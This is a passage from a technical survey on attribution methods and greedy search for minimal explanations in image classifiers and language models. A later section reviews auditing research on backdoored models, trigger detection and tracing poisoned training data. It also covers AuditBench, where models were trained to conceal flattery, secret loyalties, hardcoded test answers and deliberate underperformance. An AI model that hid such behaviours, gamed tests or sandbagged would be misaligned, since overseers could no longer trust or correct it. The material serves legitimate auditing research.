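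Florence-2's curve is stronger evidence, because its first and last steps can still be compared. If G is submodular, a region's first-round gain in F is at most twice what it adds to G when added first, and at least twice what it adds to G when added last. The region that greedy search on F picks first must therefore add at least as much to G as the region it picks last. Florence-2's curve bends upward throughout, so the last region adds more than the first, and the model's response to that image is not submodular. One image is enough to refute a general claim, but it doesn't show how common such interactions are or how much they harm the search.

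### Why greedy search still scores well

Researchers usually compare region rankings by two averages. Insertion AUC (area under the curve) is the average response as regions are revealed in ranked order, so higher is better. Deletion AUC is the average response as regions are removed from the full image in the same order, so lower is better. The table gives results from *PhaseWin* for CLIP ViT-L/14, an image classifier, on 5,000 ImageNet pictures that it classified correctly, each divided into about 50 regions.

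| Method | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 0.824 | 0.139 | 1,736 |
| PhaseWin | 0.799 | 0.163 | 872 |
| HSIC-Attribution | 0.676 | 0.262 | 1,536 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.649 | 0.279 | not reported |
| RISE | 0.636 | 0.316 | 5,000 |

The last three methods produce a map of scores without searching through sets. Greedy search has a large advantage over them, but much of it comes from the choice of measure. If we average F over all the steps of a ranking with equal-sized regions, we get

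insertion AUC − deletion AUC + G(V).

Greedy search on F thus maximizes, at each step, the next term of the difference between the two measures used to evaluate it. In the results, it does this better than methods designed for other objectives.

These results are much weaker evidence about the size of explanations. An image with 50 regions and an insertion AUC of 0.824 may need as many as 18 of them to reach a probability of 0.5, and this AUC puts no limit on the number needed to reach 0.9. As with Streak, the paper doesn't compare the greedy sets with the best sets of the same size. Scoring every set of up to three of 50 regions would take 20,875 model calls per image, about twelve times as many as the greedy search used.

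Some published results show directly that greedy search can miss better rankings. In the 2024 experiments on bird photographs, a search over 100 square patches had an insertion AUC of 0.616 and a deletion AUC of 0.102. When the HSIC-Attribution map first grouped those patches into 25 regions of four, the insertion AUC rose to 0.726 and the deletion AUC fell to 0.061. The finer search could have built all the same sets by adding each region's four patches one after another. It didn't, perhaps because single patches reveal too little on their own. The effectiveness term also changes with the partition, so the score may be partly responsible too.

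PhaseWin approximates greedy search but occasionally scores higher. For objects that Grounding DINO failed to detect in the MS COCO dataset, PhaseWin had an insertion AUC of 0.216 with 2,160 model calls, while greedy search had 0.210 with 10,100. The difference is small, but it means greedy search did not find the best ranking for every image.

### PhaseWin's replacement assumptions

PhaseWin saves model calls by not rescoring every region after each pick. It works in phases:

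1. Score all remaining regions and add the best one. Its gain becomes the reference for the phase.
2. Discard regions whose gains are a very small fraction of the reference, postpone those with moderate gains, and keep the rest.
3. Rescore only the most promising of the kept regions and add them one by one, until a gain falls too far below the reference. Then start a new phase.

For Grounding DINO with fixed settings, PhaseWin took 537, 707 and 1,193 calls for 50, 64 and 100 regions, while greedy search took 2,549, 4,133 and 10,100. The number of calls grew roughly in proportion to the number of regions for PhaseWin, and with the square of the number of regions for greedy search.

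To explain why the shortcut works, *PhaseWin* replaces global submodularity with three assumptions, in addition to requiring that F be monotone:

- The regions fall into blocks, such as the parts of an object. Most of F depends only on which blocks the set touches, and this part is monotone and submodular. Further regions from a touched block add only a small remainder, always less than any new block adds.
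- Every untouched block still has at least one candidate that the search has not discarded.
- F lies between two increasing linear functions of G.

Under the first two assumptions, PhaseWin reaches nearly 1 − 1/e of the best F, minus an allowance for the remainders, if it discards very little and always picks a region close to the best. The third assumption extends a weaker version of this guarantee to G. The paper gives no measured values for the constants in these bounds.

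The first assumption contradicts the complement identity if any block contains two or more regions. Under that assumption, a region in such a block gains at least as much as the smallest block is worth if it is added first, but less than that if it is added last, because other regions from its block have already been added. F gives every region the same gain in both positions, so the assumption can hold only if every block is a single region. There are then as many blocks as regions, and the paper's limit on model calls, which grows with the product of the two numbers, is quadratic again. This theory therefore doesn't explain the measured savings.

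Monotonicity is also doubtful. For 2,000 pictures that CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified, greedy search found sets of regions that gave the true class an average probability of 0.74. On the full picture, the true class's probability can't exceed 0.5, because the model gave another class a higher one. Adding the remaining regions therefore lowered G, and also lowered F unless those regions strongly supported the true class by themselves.

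Across 27,000 combinations of image, model and target class, greedy search beat PhaseWin by more than 0.1 in insertion AUC in 13.1 percent of cases, and these accounted for 54 percent of its total advantage. The paper infers that the rankings in these cases are unstable, meaning that a region's early gain is a poor guide to its later contribution. The share of such cases ranged from 7.7 percent for ResNet-101 to 20.1 percent for CLIP RN101. In the three most extreme cases, dividing the image into fewer regions largely closed the gap, which fits the earlier result for birds. The 13.1 percent figure compares PhaseWin only with greedy search, so it leaves out any image on which both are far from the best ranking.

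### Learning a score that is submodular by design

Another approach is to build a score that is certain to be submodular. Manupriya, Menta and colleagues (2022) do this in *Improving Attribution Methods by Learning Submodular Functions*, using a neural network whose structure guarantees submodularity and fitting it to the attribution maps that existing methods produce. A feature's final attribution is how much it adds to the learned score when other highly rated features are already present, so redundant features lose credit. Manupriya and colleagues report that combining several maps this way worked better than individual gradient-based methods and earlier ways of combining maps. The results also agreed well with heatmaps that people drew for some ImageNet pictures.

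If the learned score is also monotone, greedy search on it has the full 1 − 1/e guarantee, and Wolsey's theorem bounds the number of features it needs to reach a target score. Both guarantees apply only to the learned score, so a set that reaches 90 percent of that score may not be sufficient to guarantee the classifier's prediction, just as a minimum explanation of a LIME model may not be sufficient for the network. Agreement with human heatmaps doesn't show that a set is sufficient either, since classifiers can rely on pixels that look meaningless to people.

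More training can't remove the gap if the model responds to combinations of regions. Suppose a classifier's response is 1 when two regions are both visible and 0 otherwise. Under a submodular score, the scores of the two single regions must add up to at least the score of the pair plus the score of the empty set. The classifier's responses violate this by 1, so any submodular score must be off by at least 1/4 on at least one of the four sets.

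## Language models, from prompt passages to attention heads

Researchers usually explain a language model's output by selecting either the prompt passages that account for it or the internal components that produce it. In both cases, they have recently measured how strongly the candidate passages or components interact, which few studies of image classifiers have done.

### Attributing an answer to passages

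Suppose a prompt contains a hundred sentences from retrieved documents, followed by a question. Context attribution tries to find the sentences that the answer depends on. The score v(S) measures how likely the model is to give its original answer, given the question and only the sentences in S. *ContextCite* (2024) computes this score from the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word pieces the model generates one at a time). It removes random groups of sentences and fits a sparse linear model to the resulting scores, much as LIME does.

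A linear model gives each passage a fixed weight, so it can't represent passages that matter only together. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the example of a film review with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Additive methods credit "never" and "fails" separately, although the praise comes from the pair. Their method, SPEX, searches for important groups of features without trying every group. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut the number of model runs about tenfold. ProxySPEX works as follows:

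1. Keep or mask each sentence at random, run the model on the masked prompt, and record the score of the original answer. The experiments used up to 8n·log2(n) masked prompts for n features, or about 5,300 for 100 sentences.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to predict the score from which sentences are present. These are small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before.
3. Rewrite the trees as a sum of terms, called Fourier coefficients, with one term per group of sentences, and keep only the largest. On two datasets, about 200 terms predicted the score as well as the full sum.
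4. Optionally, re-estimate those terms by regression on the recorded scores.

The coefficient of a pair is a quarter of its average interaction over all contexts. If the coefficient is positive, the score is not submodular. A coefficient of zero does not rule out positive interactions, because negative ones can cancel them.

ProxySPEX chooses features by solving an integer program rather than by greedy search. The program finds exactly which r features to remove to change the fitted score the most. According to Butler and colleagues, removing these features changed the model's output over 20 percent more than removing those chosen by an additive fit. The selection is optimal for the fitted score, but how good it is for the language model depends on how well the score fits that model.

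### How strongly passages interact

Kang and colleagues compared additive fits with fits that include interactions. The table gives R², the share of the variation in v across random masks that each fit predicts. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require steps such as counting or adding. A dash means there were too many groups to fit.

| Input | Additive | Up to pairs | Up to triples | Up to fours | SPEX |
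|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | – | – | 0.63 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | – | – | 0.58 |
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | – | – | 0.71 |

On short HotpotQA inputs, an additive score leaves 62 percent of the variation unexplained. This falls to 37 percent when the score includes pairs and to 16 percent when it includes groups of four, even though three sentences are enough to answer any of the questions. Additive scores do much better on short film reviews, where most words make the verdict more positive or more negative on their own.

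SPEX needed few terms, on average 73 to 108 for HotpotQA, depending on input length, and 36 to 77 for DROP. Most terms involved fewer than five features. However, Kang and colleagues had set the search to recover groups of up to about five, so it would probably have missed larger ones.

These fits describe prompts with about half the sentences missing. With 100 sentences, a random mask keeps fewer than 30 only about once in 60,000 draws, so R² barely measures the fit on sets as small as an explanation. The results also depend on the scale of the score. For HotpotQA and DROP the score was logarithmic, so two passages that each double the answer's probability don't interact, though they would have increasing returns on the probability scale.

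Butler and colleagues found that large interactions tend to be hierarchical. When they dropped one feature from a group with a large coefficient, the remaining group's coefficient was also among the largest more than 80 percent of the time. They measured this on 20 inputs each for a sentiment classifier and a model that matches images with captions, neither of which generates text.

Forward greedy search can fail even when there is a hierarchy. In the earlier trigger example, where a and b count only together, the hierarchy is perfect because the coefficients of a, b and the pair all have the same size. But neither feature adds anything to the empty set, so the nonzero coefficients of a and b help only methods that average over random contexts, such as the regression of Hsieh and colleagues. In parity, only the pair has a nonzero coefficient, so the single-feature coefficients don't help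 those methods either. In simulations by Butler and colleagues, boosted trees did poorly on functions of this kind.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) introduces ProxySHAP, a successor to ProxySPEX that computes interaction scores directly from the trees. ProxySPEX's scores are less accurate because it first discards small coefficients, keeping just enough to make up 95 percent of the sum of squares.

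Repeated evidence causes a different problem. Some attribution tests mask one passage and check whether the answer changes. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) points out that the answer can stay the same if the fact also appears elsewhere in the document. In the same study, ContextCite's rankings were only moderately stable when the number of random removals rose from 64 to 128. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) added near-duplicate passages to prompts and found that methods that score each passage separately failed there too. Backward greedy search keeps one copy, which is correct if the goal is a sufficient reason. Someone who wants to remove a false claim from the prompt needs a contrastive reason, which includes every copy.

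### Choosing attention heads

Most language models are transformers, in which components called attention heads move information between positions in the text. Li and colleagues looked for the heads that make Pythia-410M, a small model with 384 heads, respond to how often a symbol appears in a prompt. Each prompt contains 200 symbols, each either B or C, followed by 50 copies of A. It also requests one of two words, "various" or "successful", neither of which is correct. The count effect is how much the model's preference between the two words shifts when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150.

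The selection has three stages:

1. Rank all 384 heads by how much their direct contribution to the preference changes with the count, and keep the top 192.
2. Intervene on each of these heads alone, and keep the best 48.
3. Run forward greedy search on the 48, scoring each candidate together with the heads already chosen, up to a maximum of 12.

The score averages two measurements, removal and recovery. Removal is the share of the count effect that disappears when the chosen heads output zero. Recovery is how closely the effect reappears when their outputs are replaced by averages from prompts with the other count. Both interventions leave the other heads running, so the result resembles a contrastive reason and doesn't show that the chosen heads would be sufficient alone.

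The paper's 1 − e^(−γ) guarantee covers only sets drawn from the 48 heads, and Li and colleagues don't prove the monotonicity and weak submodularity it requires. It also applies to a raw utility, which sums the signed changes from the interventions, while the search uses a score that penalizes overshooting. Suppose removing either of two heads eliminates 75 percent of the count effect, and their contributions add up. Removing both reverses the effect, leaving −50 percent of it. Removing the second head raises the raw ablation gain from 0.75 to 1.5 but lowers the removal score from 0.75 to 0.5.

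Li and colleagues therefore audited the score that the search uses. For each of four symbol orderings, they took two pools of eight heads, one with the top-ranked heads and one drawn at random from the 48. They scored all 256 subsets of each pool to find the exact optimum for every size. In the table, the second and third columns come from the main experiment and the others from the audit. A perfect score is 1, and the shortfall is the largest gap between the greedy score and the best score at any size from one to eight.

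| Symbol order | Heads chosen | Effect removed | Negative gains | Lowest γ | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 1 | 91% | 31% | −5.8 | 0.021 |
| All Cs first | 12 | 66% | 17% | −2.6 | 0.043 |
| Alternating | 3 | 92% | 28% | −4.9 | 0.027 |
| Random | about 7 | 87% | 22% | −3.9 | 0.035 |

Adding a head often lowered the score, and γ was far below zero, so the theorem would guarantee nothing for this score. Greedy search still came close to the optimum in every pool.

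The penalty for overshooting can produce negative ratios like those in the table even when the heads don't interact. Suppose the heads' contributions add up exactly and the current set removes 90 percent of the effect. One more head would remove another 60 percentage points, and a second would restore 50. Adding only the first overshoots and lowers the score by 0.4, while adding only the second lowers it by 0.5. Adding both brings removal to exactly 100 percent and raises the score by 0.1, which gives a ratio of −9.

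The audit does not show how close the full search came to its optimum, because there are about 70 billion ways to choose 12 heads from 48. Smaller results are easier to check. The single head chosen for the first ordering is a minimum explanation, since only the empty set is smaller. Scoring the 1,176 single heads and pairs in the pool would show whether three heads are the minimum for the alternating order. For comparison, the greedy search scores 510 sets when it selects 12 heads. Neither check covers heads that the screening discarded. Because the screening scores heads one at a time, it can discard heads that matter only together.

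### Backup heads in circuit discovery

A circuit is a set of internal components that together produce a behavior. Many methods find circuits by backward search, deleting components or connections whose removal hardly changes the output. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that its own method, ACDC, and two others do not identify both of two attention heads when either head alone can switch on an output.

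In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) study a well-known case in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence about Mary and John that stops just before naming the person John gives a drink to, the model predicts "Mary", mainly through three attention heads known as name-movers. Removing all three changes the model's margin in favor of the correct name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

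A pruning search that tolerates an 11 percent loss could therefore delete all three name-movers. Rescoring would then show that the backups matter, and the search would keep them. The resulting circuit would work, but it would not be the one the intact model mainly uses.

Gong and colleagues propose measuring the effect of every other head twice, with and without the name-movers present, and ranking the heads by how much their effect grows when the name-movers are removed. This takes 284 evaluations for 141 heads and captures interactions of every order between a head and the removed group. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best score computed on the intact model. The top of the list was less reliable, with an average precision of 0.557, though the intact-model score reached only 0.098. Adding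 the highest-ranked heads to the original circuit reduced its measured incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. The method depends on knowing which heads to remove. When Gong and colleagues removed other groups of three heads with a similar effect on the output, the ranking was worse than chance.

Some circuits have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed an entire circuit from each of four models and searched the remaining connections with the same method. The new circuits reproduced almost none of the behavior. The search could still have missed a backup spread over many connections.

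### Logical gates and two kinds of minimal circuit

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) classifies the ways components combine as AND, OR or ADDER gates. With two inputs that can each be on or off, an AND gate outputs 1 if both are on, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is on, and an ADDER gate outputs the number that are on.

| Gate | Change when one input is restored and the other is off | Change when one input is removed and the other is on | Interaction |
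|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Most discovery methods remove connections from the intact model, a procedure called noising, so they miss OR gates. Denoising restores connections in a disrupted model, so it misses AND gates. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) combines the two procedures. It assigns connections that only noising detects to AND gates, those that only denoising detects to OR gates, and those that both detect to ADDER gates. Denoising and noising measure, respectively, the first and last gains that curvature compares. This classification can be wrong when a component has several roles. If x feeds an AND gate with y and an OR gate with z, both procedures detect it, so it looks like part of an ADDER gate.

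The gates also show why no single small circuit suits every purpose. A sufficient circuit needs both inputs of an AND gate but only one input of an OR gate, so ACDC is correct to omit the other OR input if the goal is a minimum sufficient reason. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* proves that the smallest complete circuit contains every input of the OR and ADDER gates and one input of each AND gate.

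Minimality can be guaranteed, but the guarantees that take little computation are weak. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four levels of minimality. Besides subset-minimal and minimum circuits, they define quasi-minimal circuits, which contain at least one essential component, and locally minimal circuits, from which no single component can be removed. For a model with 384 heads, binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about nine checks, while repeated deletion takes up to 73,920 checks to find a locally minimal one.

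Their example shows that a locally minimal set of components can be much larger than the smallest one. Six components compute x2, x1, x1, x1 XOR x2, x1 XOR x2, and 0, and the model outputs the XOR of all six, which equals x2. Backward search can delete only the sixth component, because removing any other one changes the output. It stops with five components, although the first alone computes x2.

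Hadad and colleagues also use blocking sets, groups of components whose removal breaks the behavior. If adding components never breaks a working circuit, every working circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. Ten blocking sets with no members in common would then prove that every working circuit has at least ten components. The XOR example violates this condition, because removing the first component breaks the full model, yet the second and fourth components work without it. Hadad and colleagues tested their algorithms on vision models, not language models, using a program that verifies a circuit over a continuous range of inputs.

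### Where heads differ from passages

Greedy search has the same mathematics for attention heads as for prompt passages, and some of the same tools work for both. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to groups of 96 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, using the model's accuracy on history questions as the score. They scored 5,000 random subsets of heads, which took about two and a half hours. The heads selected with ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy on new questions than those selected with an additive fit. Interactions accounted for more of the score in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer.

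Removing an attention head is harder to define than removing a passage. A prompt with one sentence deleted is still a prompt, but a head always outputs something, so removing it means replacing that output, and zero may be a value the rest of the network never receives. Li and colleagues tested the same head sets with eight combinations of replacement values, including zeros, averages and outputs copied from other prompts. The lowest removal score was 0.81 for the set chosen with all Bs first, but only 0.52 for the set chosen with all Cs first.

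Researchers usually evaluate circuits over many prompts, but averaging doesn't make the score monotone. Bassan and colleagues' result for whole models relies on averaging over inputs that agree on the kept features, and replacing a head's output with a fixed value doesn't do this. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), the score is not monotone. A circuit of 79 heads kept about 60 percent of the model's margin for the correct answer, and adding 110 more heads made the circuit better than the whole model, because restoring many of the remaining heads lowers the score. A pruning search on such a model should therefore continue past the first deletion that takes the score below its target, as Carter and colleagues do for input features.

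## Attribution tools tried on models with known faults

A safety auditor can use attribution to find what caused a bad output or, before a release, to rule out that the model relies on something it should not, such as an applicant's home district or a hidden trigger phrase. Ruling this out is much harder, even if every explanation is correct and as small as possible.

Suppose a loan model approves anyone who has a high income, or who lives in a favored district and is under 40. This is the function x1 OR (x2 AND x3) again. For an applicant who meets all three conditions, high income alone is the minimum explanation. But an auditor who concluded from this that the model ignores district would be wrong, because district and age together also suffice for approval. For an applicant under 40 with a low income, district decides the outcome.

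### Why ruling out takes more work

One example is enough to establish a cause. If changing some features changes the output, those features are a contrastive reason, however the auditor found them. A poor search may return too many features or none, but the auditor can check whether a given set changes the output by running the model on the changed input.

To rule out a feature r for a single prediction, the auditor must show that r belongs to no subset-minimal sufficient reason, which means that every sufficient set containing r stays sufficient without it. With 20 features, 524,288 sets contain r. Contrastive reasons don't help, because in the strict case a feature appears in some subset-minimal contrastive reason exactly when it appears in some subset-minimal sufficient reason.

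The auditor can change r in many randomly chosen cases and see whether the output changes. If it never does in N cases, r matters in fewer than about 3/N of cases, with 95 percent confidence. For 10,000 cases, that limit is 0.03 percent, which is useful when r is an applicant's district but not when it is a trigger phrase that almost never occurs in the sample.

A score of zero doesn't show that a feature is irrelevant either, because a feature that determines the prediction can have a Shapley value of 0, as in the earlier two-feature example.

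### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau and colleagues prove a more general limit for every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline distribution. For linearity, the relevant case here is a model that adds up one function per feature. Each feature's score then depends only on its own function g, and equals g(x) minus the average of g.

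The table shows three possible functions for a feature whose baseline values are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The input being explained has the value 0.

| Function g | Effect of small changes to the input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | none | 0 |
| g(x) = x | output changes by the same amount | 0 |
| 0 within 0.1 of the input, −1 elsewhere | none | 0.9 |

The first two functions have the same score, but only the second responds to small changes. The third has a high score but doesn't respond. We can keep g fixed near the input and change it elsewhere until its average, and therefore the score, takes any value we like. So for any two kinds of behavior near the input, there are two models, one with each behavior, that have identical scores. A rule that uses only the scores must give the same answer for both, so in the worst case it does no better than random guessing. This includes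 rules for deciding whether a model relies on a spurious feature.

The theorem assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain such functions, a condition neural networks easily satisfy, and that some baseline values lie outside the neighborhood. It covers only what an auditor can infer from the scores. An auditor who can also run the model can tell the first two functions apart with one query at 0.05, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such direct queries once the question is clear.

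One reply is that the scores are meant for a different question. Sarpong and Commey treat the baseline as part of the user's question, namely "Compared to what?" On this view, the 0.9 in the third row is correct, because the output at this input is 0.9 higher than average. This justifies the score, but it doesn't justify using the score to predict the effect of a small change.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that the theorem depends on complex functions, for which failure is unsurprising, and offers no way forward. The paper proves its own impossibility result for simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes attributing predictions to groups of features instead. The objection about complexity is partly right. If we know that g is a straight line, its score at x = 0.5 is half its slope, so the score reveals the slope. But at x = 0 every straight line scores 0, so the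 score doesn't reveal the slope there.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the role of such background knowledge. It defines an explanation as informative if it narrows down how the model might classify a random sample of other inputs more than the prediction alone does. SHAP values are informative for decision trees of small depth but not for trees of unlimited depth. The same is true of anchors, which are rules that preserve the prediction for a stated share of matching inputs, much like δ-sufficient reasons, so the problem also affects methods that are not complete and linear.

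*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) shows that SHAP values also become informative when they are guaranteed to stay nearly constant around the input. In the table, the score of g(x) = x ranges from −0.1 to 0.1 within 0.1 of the input, so a guarantee that the score varies by at most 0.01 there would exclude that function. But SHAP values can be stable only if the model is, so the auditor needs evidence about the model from another source.

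### Triggers and spurious cues in the input

Experiments with planted faults test whether attribution can at least find a cause. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on artifacts they had added to the data. Feature attribution and two other kinds of explanation were ineffective at detecting these artifacts when the user didn't know which one to look for, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution also pointed to artifacts in models that did not rely on them.

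A blur affects the whole background, so no search can find a small set of regions that represents it. For visible artifacts, users may fail to notice what the explanation shows. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares the explanations of models with and without a spurious cue and finds that some methods may reveal unknown cues, so explanations can contain a signal that a person would miss. The comparison needs a model without the cue, which an auditor may not have.

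*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) planted triggers in image classifiers. Attribution tools did poorly at identifying the triggers even in images that contained them, so the cause was not a lack of suitable inputs. The result doesn't show whether the search or the score was at fault. Tools that generate new images to reveal what a network responds to were competitive without needing images that contained the triggers. Even with the best of these tools, people picked the right answer from eight options less than half the time, compared with one time in eight by guessing.

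Attribution has worked much better on single trigger words. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) uses a detector to flag suspicious inputs, then attributes the alert to individual words. For the model Qwen3-VL, the trigger word ranked first in 499 of 500 cases. For another model, BLIP, removing or replacing the top-ranked word cleared the alert in 1,318 of 1,500 examples. This is an easy search problem because one word accounts for most of the effect. The two-part trigger among decoys would be a harder test. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) finds that integrated gradients highlights the trigger when it is a planted word, but highlights no single token when the trigger is not a word.

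Attribution can highlight a trigger only in an input that contains one, so it also depends on the detector. On BLIP, the detector caught 92.4 percent of triggered inputs but also flagged 9.93 percent of clean ones. If one input in 1,000 contains a trigger, only about one alert in 108 is real, and attribution still ranks a word first in each of the other 107.

### Tracing a backdoor to its training data

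Some methods attribute an output to training examples instead of parts of the input. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tests them on a language model with a conditional backdoor, which activates only with both a trigger and a particular kind of prompt. The training data also contained harmless examples with the trigger. In the table, AUPRC measures how well a method ranks the responsible examples above the others, where 1 is perfect. The last column gives the share of harmless trigger examples that the method wrongly selected.

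| Method | AUPRC | Harmless trigger examples selected |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn, scoring the answer's logit | 0.872 | 0.1% |
| TracIn, scoring the loss on the response | 0.481 | 2.9% |
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.492 | 21.2% |
| Random selection | – | 10.2% |

TracIn estimates an example's influence from gradients. The first two TracIn rows differ only in the objective, meaning what they measure influence on, so the objective caused the failure in the second. Similarity selected examples that shared the trigger but not the other condition. Removing the top 10 percent of examples according to the best method cut the attack's success rate from 80.9 to about 5 percent, which confirms that the selection contained a cause, though removing far fewer examples might have been enough.

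*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports nearly the opposite ranking for a simpler backdoor, planted in 5 percent of 5,000 examples. A method based on representation gradients found the poisoned examples almost perfectly, while the usual gradient-based methods did poorly. The paper attributes this to how similar the clean and poisoned examples were. A different objective might also have helped the gradient-based methods, as it helped TracIn, but the comparison can't show whether it would have.

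### Finding internal causes

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, looked for causes inside an OpenAI model that had been fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and then misbehaved on other subjects too. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features that people can often interpret. Their method has three steps:

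1. Collect 35 pairs of misaligned and acceptable answers, each pair from the same prompt.
2. Use gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature favored the misaligned answer, and keep the top 100.
3. Strengthen or suppress each of these features and check whether the model's behavior changes.

More of these features changed the behavior than did features in a comparison set, the 100 whose activity differed most between this model and an aligned one. Adding the strongest of these features to an aligned model increased misalignment by 53 percent. That feature also ranked first in a separate experiment on a model that wrongly validated users' beliefs.

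The estimate in the second step avoids running the model once for each of about two million features, but it relies on the gradient staying roughly constant. Suppose an output is a sigmoid of a sum that equals 6, and one feature contributes 8 of it. Removing the feature lowers the output from 0.998 to 0.12, but the gradient estimate is a drop of only 0.02. Like leave-one-out scores, the estimate also misses features with backups. The causes confirmed in the third step still stand, but features outside the top 100 may also be causes.

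High scores can also mislead. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies a backdoor that makes a language model answer in French. In late layers, a feature can score high because it helps produce French words, even though changing it doesn't control the backdoor. The fault is in the objective, which rewards contributing to the output instead of deciding whether the backdoor activates. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), SAE feature scores in a sentiment task often failed to predict which way changing the feature would move the output. The samples were small, and the paper set its intervention strength using a different output measure from the one it tested, so the scores may not be the only cause of the failures.

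Detecting a fault can be easier than locating it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) distinguishes triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly on several planted backdoors, including one trained to evade methods that read activations.

### When an auditor has to use the evidence

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested in *AuditBench* whether such tools help an auditor find a model's hidden behavior. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 behaviors, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to admit it. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behavior. The agent succeeded if any guess was right.

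With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write varied text for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent. SAEs gave little benefit overall, but for one model that opposed AI regulation, they raised success from 1 to 8 runs out of 16. The best prompting tools succeeded in 15. The SAE tool listed active features without estimating their effect on the output, so the experiment did not test attribution scores.

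Some failures clearly came from the agent. For a model that cheated by hardcoding the answers to programming tests, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A stronger agent might have followed up on those features. In other cases, the tool may have found nothing relevant, because it read activations from only 50 generic prompts and some behaviors appear only in specific situations. The overall success rates don't separate the agent's failures from the tool's.

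These rates also mean that a clean audit can rule out little. Suppose an auditor thinks a model has a 10 percent chance of hiding one of these behaviors. If the best tool finds nothing, that chance falls only to about 4.5 percent, even if the tool never raises a false alarm. For the hardest group of models, where the average success rate was 22.2 percent, it falls only to 8 percent.

People have had mixed results too. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which three of four teams found a planted objective. In another exercise they cite, people with access only to a model's inputs and outputs could not identify models that deliberately underperformed.

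Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow fine-tuning can leave recognizable traces. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues therefore studied behaviors that nobody had planted in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were renamed "a" and "b". An AI agent tried different edits and found that the parameter names were a contrastive reason for the error.

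They then tested whether tools that read activations help an AI predict the effect of such edits. SAEs and two tools that describe activations in words did not improve predictions over reading the conversation alone, although all three had helped with planted faults. The result was the same with predictors from three companies, so a weak predictor is probably not the whole explanation. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior but almost never connected them. One tool's outputs explicitly stated a causal link for 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behavior.

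### What developers report

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it "experimented with" attribution graphs, SAE features and activation oracles as practical tools in its alignment assessment. Attribution graphs trace how internal features influence one another and the output. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, Anthropic also used gradient attribution on that model to identify SAE features that affected its behavior.

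OpenAI presents its SAE work as research, not as part of a release decision. As of December 2026, no government testing body seems to have published how much weight it gives feature attribution in a safety assessment.

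## Checks that show whether a greedy explanation is near-minimal

An auditor who receives a six-feature explanation can't tell from the explanation alone whether two features would have been enough. If the six features reach the target score, the minimum is at most six. To show that six is near-minimal, the auditor also needs a lower bound, which is a proof that no explanation can have fewer than a certain number of features. If the lower bound were four, the six-feature explanation would be at most 1.5 times as large as the minimum.

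### Confirming the upper bound

The upper bound holds only if the set's true score reaches the target, and the search's estimate of that score tends to be too high. Suppose 50 candidate sets all have a true score of 0.85, and the search estimates each score from 100 samples. The highest estimate will typically be about 0.93, so a search with a target of 0.9 stops at a set that misses it. Fresh samples avoid this bias because the search didn't use them to choose the set. If the prediction stays the same in 930 of 1,000 fresh samples, the true score is above 0.91 with 95 percent confidence.

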